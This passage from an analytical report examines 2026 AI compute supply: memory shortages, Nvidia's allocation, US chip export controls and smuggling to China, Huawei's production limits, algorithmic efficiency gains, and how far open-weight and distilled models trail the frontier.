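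| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind | Taiwan; United States, through American equipment | Chokepoint, also short of capacity |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States | Chokepoint for governments, also short of capacity |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL | Taiwan, for most of it | Mostly a temporary shortage |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, except for Huawei | Chokepoint for the US government only |
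| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom, optical-module makers | United States; China, in part | Temporary shortage |
| Power | Utilities, turbine makers | The authorities at each site | Temporary and local shortage |

HBM is the hardest of these to classify. None of its three makers could stop the others from producing it, and a buyer that lost one could in principle turn to the other two. But South Korean companies hold 83% of the market, so their government could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. China could also halt fabrication and packaging in Taiwan by war or blockade, but that would cut off much of China's own electronics industry.

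### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand for AI chips has caused a shortage of nearly all kinds of memory, because HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories. A gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so each order from an AI company displaces more memory for phones and computers than the order itself contains. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects that data centers will consume about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

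Micron's average DRAM price rose by about 60% in a single quarter, and the company's gross margin reached 84.9%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*. A Bank of America analyst estimated that memory now accounts for about 35% of AI infrastructure spending.

Cloud companies and AI firms get memory first. The Chinese journalist 鲍 relays industry estimates that buyers typically get only 60–70% of the memory they want (*报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄*). Phone and PC makers can expect less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. Memory makers settle the next year's quotas mostly in July and August, and some smaller buyers didn't know this. Buyers who knew kept quiet, because more applicants would have meant less memory for each.

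Buyers also have to pay early. By June, Micron had signed 16 long-term agreements, mostly for five years, with customers that included four hyperscalers. The contracts are take-or-pay, so customers owe the money even if they no longer want the chips. Customers had backed them with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. In return, they got a maximum price near the spring 2026 market level, while Micron got a minimum price that would keep its margin above its best in any earlier boom. Suppliers often ask for 25–30% of the price in advance, according to *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report. At that rate, if memory makes up 35% of the $38 billion cost of a 1 GW site, someone has to put down $3–4 billion for memory long before the site earns any revenue.

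Reports that memory makers have sold everything are somewhat exaggerated. In August, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) described the 2027 negotiations as largely complete, and other reports said that the three makers had allocated all their DRAM and HBM for the year. But Micron's chief executive said in November that the company had sold 75% of its 2027 supply. SK Hynix told investors in October that it was effectively sold out through 2029, but its long-term agreements cover only a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The rest probably consists of looser promises that SK Hynix could still change. A new buyer might therefore find some memory, but only by outbidding customers who expect to get it.

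Phone, computer and car makers have lost out most visibly. Framework, a small computer maker, had to reduce the memory in PCs that customers had already ordered, after suppliers backed out of agreements. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* warns that smaller companies, universities and even governments will also pay more and get less access to computing power. For a small AI developer, the shortage mostly means paying more to rent computing power, since cloud companies pass on their memory costs.

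New factories will help, but slowly, because each takes several years and $15–20 billion to build. Micron expects the first wafers from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027 and plans to open a second in late 2028. Counterpoint Research expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, expects memory demand to grow by 50–60% in 2027 alone. If both forecasts are right, then even if the industry could meet all of 2026's demand, its expanded capacity would meet only about four-fifths of 2027's. However, Chey has an interest in making buyers worry about shortages, and high prices should reduce some of that demand.

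The shortage will probably end as earlier ones did, with too many factories and falling prices. SK Hynix thinks it could last through 2030. Even after it ends, the same three companies will probably make most of the world's HBM.

### Why clusters depend on allocation

Anyone can buy one AI chip from a reseller or rent one by the hour. A developer that wants 100,000 needs about six days of Nvidia's entire 2026 production. If each chip has eight stacks of HBM, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do, the order also requires 800,000 stacks, along with packages, switches and a large power supply. These quantities are small compared with yearly output, but other buyers have already reserved most of it, so the developer needs a supplier to set some aside.

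The end of single-chip scaling made this problem much worse. Nvidia now takes 12 days to produce 200,000 chips, the number in Colossus. If clock rates had kept rising, 11,400 chips could have matched them, and Nvidia could produce that many in 17 hours. A mid-sized company or a university consortium might find that many on the open market even in a year when supply is short.

A cluster also needs all its parts at about the same time, because chips can't contribute without switches and power. The scarcest part therefore sets the size of the cluster. If a supplier filled only 60–70% of an order for 100,000 chips, as memory makers do with their customers, the developer could still train its model, but the run would take roughly 40–70% longer.

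### Nvidia's purchases and the hyperscalers' own chips

Nvidia reserves parts years before it sells the finished chips. In one quarter of 2026, its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion, mainly for memory, according to chief financial officer Colette Kress, quoted by Jon Peddie Research. That was nearly three times its revenue for the quarter. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes further deals, worth billions of dollars, that pay for expansion in packaging, substrates, optics and chip testing through 2028. By November, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion.

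Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that these purchases leave Nvidia's rivals without enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. They do make it harder for a new chip company to secure capacity, because it can't promise suppliers comparable sums. But they haven't stopped Google from getting more chips made. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

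Nvidia can't meet all the demand for its own chips either. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026) reports Kress's August forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. Supply limited that figure, but customers' plans pointed to a doubling. If that means twice the revenue, Nvidia expected to leave about 15% of demand unmet. It has since raised the forecast, but it still has to decide which customers wait.

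The largest buyers have a clear advantage in that decision. Hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue in the quarter before that forecast, according to CIO Dive. Amazon has agreed to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs, equal to a third of Nvidia's 2026 output, or twenty clusters of 100,000 chips. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the big technology companies had committed to nearly $2 trillion in purchases by August, including $811 billion from Google.

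Nvidia also has a reason to help smaller buyers. Google and Amazon both buy from Nvidia and compete with it, and Nvidia would be in a weak position if they were the only large buyers left. The other $40 billion of its data center revenue came from specialist cloud companies, businesses and industrial customers. New developers can rent from those cloud companies, so Nvidia's self-interest keeps some capacity outside the hyperscalers' control. But a new developer's prospects may then depend on whether Nvidia wants the developer's cloud provider to grow.

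The hyperscalers' own chips weaken Nvidia's hold on the market, because a large developer such as Anthropic can use Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips when Nvidia has none to spare. But these chips need the same TSMC factories and HBM as Nvidia's, so during a shortage they mostly change who gets the limited supply.

Long-term contracts may be the biggest obstacle for new developers. A company founded in 2027 will find that others have reserved much of the supply for 2028 and beyond, and it can't credibly promise to buy chips for five years. Its best chance is to rent from someone who reserved too much, as Anthropic did with SpaceX.

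### Limits on the suppliers' power

The suppliers depend on AI spending as heavily as developers depend on them. By late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares had lost more than half of their peak value, partly because investors feared that this spending would slow. The Bank of Korea estimated that spending cuts by large American technology companies could reduce South Korea's exports by up to $100 billion. If the South Korean government stopped HBM shipments, it would do similar damage to its own economy. Nvidia is also exposed, because it would still owe its suppliers for parts if its customers stopped buying. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had apparently begun to doubt that its purchasing strategy could last.

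Supply pressure also pushes companies toward substitutes. Huawei designed half of its 2026 AI chips around slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. The shortage has also led Apple to ask the US government for permission to buy Chinese memory for some of its products, a request the three established memory makers oppose. Each such sale would help pay for a competitor's next factory. Replacing a machine that only one company knows how to build takes much longer.

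A supplier that stops selling can't take back the chips it has already delivered, so a developer that is cut off could keep training until its chips wore out. But it would fall behind quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a developer's fleet had been growing at that rate when its supply stopped, it would have 40% of its planned computing power after one year and 16% after two.

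## What export controls on AI chips have done

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. These export controls are the longest real test of whether control of a chokepoint can determine who builds frontier AI. The results are hard to interpret, partly because the US government has changed the rules almost every year and partly because the Chinese government now blocks some of the same chips.

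### Limits on chips, memory and tools

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

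The first rule, of October 7, 2022, required a license only for chips with both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia therefore cut the H100's link speed and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the condition on links. For slower chips, it also counted performance per square millimeter of silicon, so that suppliers couldn't get around the limit by selling more and smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. That suits inference, in which a chip spends much of its time reading parameters from memory.

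| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed | Memory speed | Legal to sell in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3.3 TB/s | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.3 TB/s | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | Without a license until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | With a license since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 GB/s | 8.0 TB/s | No |

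The 2022 rule also restricted sales of chipmaking tools, and the Netherlands and Japan later added their own restrictions. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The HBM controls hurt Huawei more than limits on Nvidia's chips could.

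The widest rule never came into force. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau published a "diffusion rule" that would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, on different terms for different groups of countries, and would also have covered the parameters of some advanced models. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

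### Sales of the H20 and H200

In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for the H20 too, which froze Chinese orders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump and warned of a $5.5 billion loss, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). By July, Nvidia expected to get its licenses.

Trump went further in December 2025 and cleared the H200 for sale to China. It has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed and is better than the H800, which Washington had blocked two years earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials now review each application for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, instead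 of presuming a refusal. The rule caps shipments of a product to China at half of what American customers receive. Buyers must also screen their own customers so that barred companies can't use the chips remotely.

Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, but few chips arrived. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizable deliveries in August. Each company could probably buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

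That restriction came from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2% of its revenue. In mid-November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced that shipments had stopped and gave no reason.

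AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. These would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. That count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would be $4,000 per chip, when an H100 originally sold for about $44,000. Either the count is too high or Nvidia's figure excludes most of those chips.

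### The rule on renting

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a license to buy advanced chips for their foreign sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this requirement in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But these companies could still rent the same chips in someone else's data center in Malaysia. The Bureau restricted that too on November 19, 2026. Its aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), was to make it harder for such companies "to train advanced SI models". The department now writes SI, for "super intelligence", instead of AI.

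An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Networked data centers count as one. The limit equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization. In 100 days, they could do about a fifteenth of the computation used to train Llama 3 405B. The rule therefore still allows a Chinese company to rent enough computing power for a modest product or some experiments, but far too little for a frontier run.

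Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license for advanced chips, although American companies there are largely exempt. The rule leaves at least one gap, because a Chinese company may still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

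Congress may take some of these decisions away from the president. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach three chip export bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. One of the three would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. The bill isn't law yet, and it would leave decisions on H200 sales to the administration.

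### How much computing power China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, or about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled or rented chips. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million.

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of what Colossus 2 had in June. According to Epoch AI, land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023, and the first building, with 19,000 H100-equivalents, was working in June 2025. Colossus 2 had about 275,000 H100-equivalents running eight months after clearing began there. Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, which is two and a half times the cost per H100-equivalent at a typical American site with Nvidia's GB200s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

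Z.ai's 1 GW data center would be far larger. When full, it could hold nearly half a million H100-equivalents, which would show that a Chinese developer can build at American scale without American chips. But that much computing power is more than half of Huawei's entire output for 2026, and Huawei has many other customers. At Horinger's cost per gigawatt, the site would also cost about $38 billion, while Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $27 million. Other Chinese chipmakers could supply some of the chips, and outside investors could provide some of the money. Still, Z.ai has reportedly switched on only part of the site, and given these numbers, most of the chips probably haven't been installed yet.

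### What limits Huawei

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half will use slower memory. About 430,000 will depend on foreign HBM that came from a stockpile or was smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 on newly smuggled HBM. Huawei's total output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

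Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The gap with Nvidia is then the product of two smaller gaps:

gap in computing output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

| Nvidia's lead | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Computing output | about 200× | about 100× |

China's memory makers are catching up quickly, but Huawei would benefit less than one might expect, because Nvidia will pair each gigabyte of memory with much more computing power. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't get the machines it needs to keep pace. Its reported yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was below 50% in 2025, compared with about 90% at TSMC. This is probably why Huawei's newest Ascend chip has about 40% less processor silicon than its predecessor, many of whose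 processor dies reportedly came from TSMC.

These forecasts depend on outside estimates of factory capacity and on both companies' published plans, so the exact multiples will be wrong. Nvidia's large lead is a safer conclusion, because it stays above 20× in 2028 even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. With optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei does somewhat better in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. By that measure, Nvidia's lead over Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM falls from 71× in 2026 to 32× in 2028.

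### Stockpiles, smuggling and renting

Chinese firms expected controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei also got processors from TSMC after it had lost the right to buy them. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped over 2 million Ascend dies to companies acting for Huawei, which would be enough for a million 910C chips at two dies each. TSMC maintains that it complied with the rules.

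Estimates of the number of Nvidia chips smuggled into China have risen sharply. Blablová and Rahman put the number for 2024 in the tens of thousands. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis now estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted chips have ended up in China. That would equal 1 to 1.8 million H100s, depending on the chip generation, and would at least roughly double the computing capacity Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. Even if all of these chips had arrived by then, China's share of the world's capacity would have been no more than about 14%.

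Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, mainly because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may export. But the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, a typical price for a server full of AI chips.

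Nanos and colleagues value this visible trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents if all were B200s. The trade data therefore support the claim of large-scale smuggling, but they account for less than half of the higher figure converted from the 1.5 GW estimate. The rest depends on the firm's private sources and on chips it believes were shipped from the United States, which it considers the largest source.

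Renting shows up less in trade data because the chips never enter China. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, found that giant Malaysian data centers had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. The reaction to the November rule also suggests that this business was large. According to reports that Nanos and colleagues collected, Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, data center owners with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks suspended loans.

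Outsiders can't always tell renting from smuggling. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone on to China. The company is under scrutiny in Washington for possible links to the Chinese government.

### The case that controls have kept China short

Chinese developers' behavior is good evidence of a shortage. They wouldn't pay smugglers or run their research from Malaysia if they could buy equally good chips at home. In 2024, Nvidia could sell them only weakened chips, but they still bought about a million. Huawei made 200,000 of its main AI chip that year. Developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024.

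Domestic chips have also been difficult to train on. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their scarce Nvidia chips for training.

This evidence doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused. Chinese AI companies have far less revenue than the American leaders and would own fewer chips even in an open market. Since the summer of 2026, Beijing has also worsened the shortage by keeping out H200s that Washington was willing to license. The controls' effect on Huawei is clearer, because its chips became harder to make when it could no longer get the TSMC processors and Korean memory it had been using.

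### The case that controls sped up Chinese alternatives

Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025 and nearly twice as many in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 90% to 50%. He had a commercial interest in making the controls look counterproductive, but Chinese buyers did have more reason to try domestic chips after losing access to the best foreign ones.

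The controls may help Huawei most with software. Nvidia's programming tools improved over many years because demanding customers kept finding faults in them. Chinese developers now have to do this with Huawei's tools, and Epoch AI thinks they may share more about their models with Huawei than American developers would with a supplier. This process has only begun, and Huawei's software remains years behind Nvidia's.

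China wanted its own AI chips well before 2022. A 2017 government plan named hardware as a weakness, and large subsidies followed. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have stayed with Nvidia, but also cut off their access to the foreign factories, tools and memory that would have let them serve those customers sooner. Huawei's growth in 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on foreign parts, so it is weak evidence that China can now do without them.

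The evidence for frugal methods is better. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and limited how widely each token's data traveled between servers, which made the chip's slower links less of a problem. DeepSeek might have looked for such methods anyway, since developers elsewhere also want to save money, but this one suited the restricted chip especially well. Chinese developers have also stayed close to the frontier. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is about half a year behind.

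### Why China can be short of chips and still close behind

One training run needs much less computing power than a frontier developer uses in total. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and China's official capacity at the end of 2025 equaled about 34 such clusters. Horinger alone could finish the run in five weeks if its chips worked as a single cluster at the same utilization, an optimistic assumption given Huawei's software. The controls would have to be many times tighter to prevent a run of this size.

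Export controls have a larger effect on a developer's other uses of chips than on final training runs. OpenAI spent about nine-tenths of its R&D compute in 2024 on work other than the final runs of released models. A Chinese developer can avoid some of that work by following what the leaders have already found, but it would need far more experiments to get ahead of them, and still more chips to serve as many customers. The controls have therefore probably hindered Chinese companies more in taking the lead than in following.

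The controls could have a much larger effect in 2027. Huawei's HBM stockpile should be gone by then, and in February Chinese developers may lose most of the capacity they rent abroad. Smuggling is unlikely to make up for both losses. Even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories will supply to it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Beijing could relieve the shortage faster by letting in the H200s, as long as Washington still licenses them.

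## How efficiency gains lower and raise the barrier to entry

Developers need less computing power every year to reach a given level of capability, because researchers keep finding better ways to train models. This helps explain how Chinese companies with few chips stay close behind the leaders. But the leaders use the improved methods too, on much larger clusters.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when researchers improve the design of the model, the training data or the training procedure. Researchers usually measure a gain by how much less compute a developer needs to match an older model. If training a model took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and a developer can match it this year with 2.5 × 10²⁴, efficiency has risen fourfold.

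### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Models from different years are hard to compare, because a test that was difficult in 2022 may be trivial for every model in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Two models that took different tests can then be compared through other models that took both, as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

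To separate better methods from more compute, they used a simple formula:

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within each generation differ in size but share methods. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that yearly gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute. By this estimate, algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

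The true rate could be very different. The estimate depends exponentially on k, and the three Llama generations give annual gains of 4×, 5× and 20×. Including statistical error widens the range to between no improvement and 50×.

An experiment on small models found much slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

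The difference could arise because Patel and Han used only public methods, tested the models on fairly easy questions and covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some methods may also work better in large training runs, which Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't account for. I would therefore use sixfold as a rough guide for frontier developers and expect less for small ones.

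### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, gets a better model for the same money.

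To see how the two effects work together, suppose that a large developer spends $140 million on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the rental cost calculated earlier for 29,000 H100s, and a small developer spends $2.3 million per run. Each year, methods become six times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation, so a dollar buys 7.8 times as much effective compute, the number of FLOP the original methods would have needed to produce the same model. The last three rows of the table show each developer's effective compute.

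| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching the large developer's first model | $140 million | $18 million | $2.3 million |
| Small developer | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Large developer, same budget every year | 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 6.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Large developer, budget growing 2.4-fold a year | 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |

After two years, the small developer can train the model that once cost $140 million, but the large developer still has 61 times as much effective compute. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, that lead corresponds to a difference of about 0.7, somewhat more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the large developer also raises its budget 2.4-fold a year, as the biggest spenders have done since 2016, its lead grows to a factor of 350 over the same two years.

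The two-year delay depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If they improved fiftyfold a year, the small developer would catch up with the first model in one year. If they didn't improve at all and only the chips got cheaper, the developer would need almost 16 years.

The value of a constant lead depends on the task. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times the budget gains almost nothing there. In trading or litigation, where one side's model competes directly with the other's, even a small lead could be very valuable. Pilz and his co-authors also point out that dangerous capabilities should appear first in the models of the largest developers and spread to others later. Governments could then begin by watching a few companies, but would have limited time to prepare before many others had the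 same capabilities.

### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

By late 2026, some frontier training runs were smaller than most outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each (Kaplan, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

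For comparison, Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3 405B in 2024. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run two years after Llama 3 would have used about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, probably took between 1 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming its chips ran at 40% utilization. Many of the 2026 Claude models therefore took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though they are much more capable.

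The disclosure covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the most important ones. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and considers about 3 × 10²⁶ possible for Fable 5. That is a guess, but it is consistent with Anthropic's wording.

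Anthropic may also get more from its training compute than its competitors do. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes so, though the company can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He published the compute figures even though they help competitors, partly because several laws on frontier AI use 10²⁶ FLOP as their threshold.

### What the rest of the fleet does

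A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That would have been less than 2% of the estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and 2.4% of Anthropic's smaller fleet.

At $140 million, the run also costs less than Anthropic spends on computing in a day and a half. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Neither company would need to spend nearly this much if one run were enough to reach the frontier.

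About 40% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 went to inference. If the final training runs of released models took about a tenth of the rest, as OpenAI's did in 2024, they accounted for about 6% of the total, and most of the remainder went to experiments and other research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how computing power is allocated as one of three ways for the public to follow what AI developers are doing, and the company has begun to publish its own measurements.

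The size of the final run therefore understates the barrier to entry, much as the cost of manufacturing a pill understates the cost of developing a drug. A newcomer with 29,000 H100s would have to know which data to use, how to design the model and which settings remain stable in a large run. The leaders learned this from thousands of smaller runs, many of which failed. Anyone who knew what they learned could repeat the final run fairly cheaply.

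The newcomer would also have to catch up with models that keep improving. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports from Kaplan's charts that Anthropic already had better models than the ones it sold. Its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled form of Ho and colleagues' measure. Three unreleased models from August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, an average gain of 3.5 points a month. At that pace, the November model was about two months ahead of Fable 5.2.

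### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models give a good idea of what developers with smaller budgets can achieve, because most of the best ones come from Chinese companies with far fewer chips than the American leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* estimated the lag at about three months on a different index. These figures compare public models, so the lag behind the leaders' best internal models may be a couple of months longer.

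Frontier models in Ho and colleagues' data improved by 0.55 a year, or about 0.18 in four months. At their average value of k, a four-month lag corresponds to only a threefold difference in effective compute. Yet Z.ai spent about one twenty-third as much on R&D compute in a year as OpenAI did in 2024. Followers must therefore be getting much of their progress without paying the full cost of the discoveries behind it.

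### Distillation

One way to do this is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The weaker model learns from worked solutions to problems it couldn't yet solve, instead of searching for solutions by trial and error. A developer with access to the stronger model's internals can also copy the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, but a competitor usually sees only the text.

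This can take the follower very little compute. If, for illustration, each of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic says MiniMax extracted from Claude contained 1,000 tokens, MiniMax would have had 13 billion tokens. Training a model that uses 35 billion parameters per token on all of them once would take 6 × 35 billion × 13 billion, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 29,000 H100s of the earlier example could do that in about four minutes.

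The four minutes don't include the compute that Anthropic used to train Claude. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic efficiency because ignoring the original model's compute makes the methods look far more efficient than they are. The leading developers also use distillation to turn a large, expensive model into a smaller one that they can run cheaply for customers.

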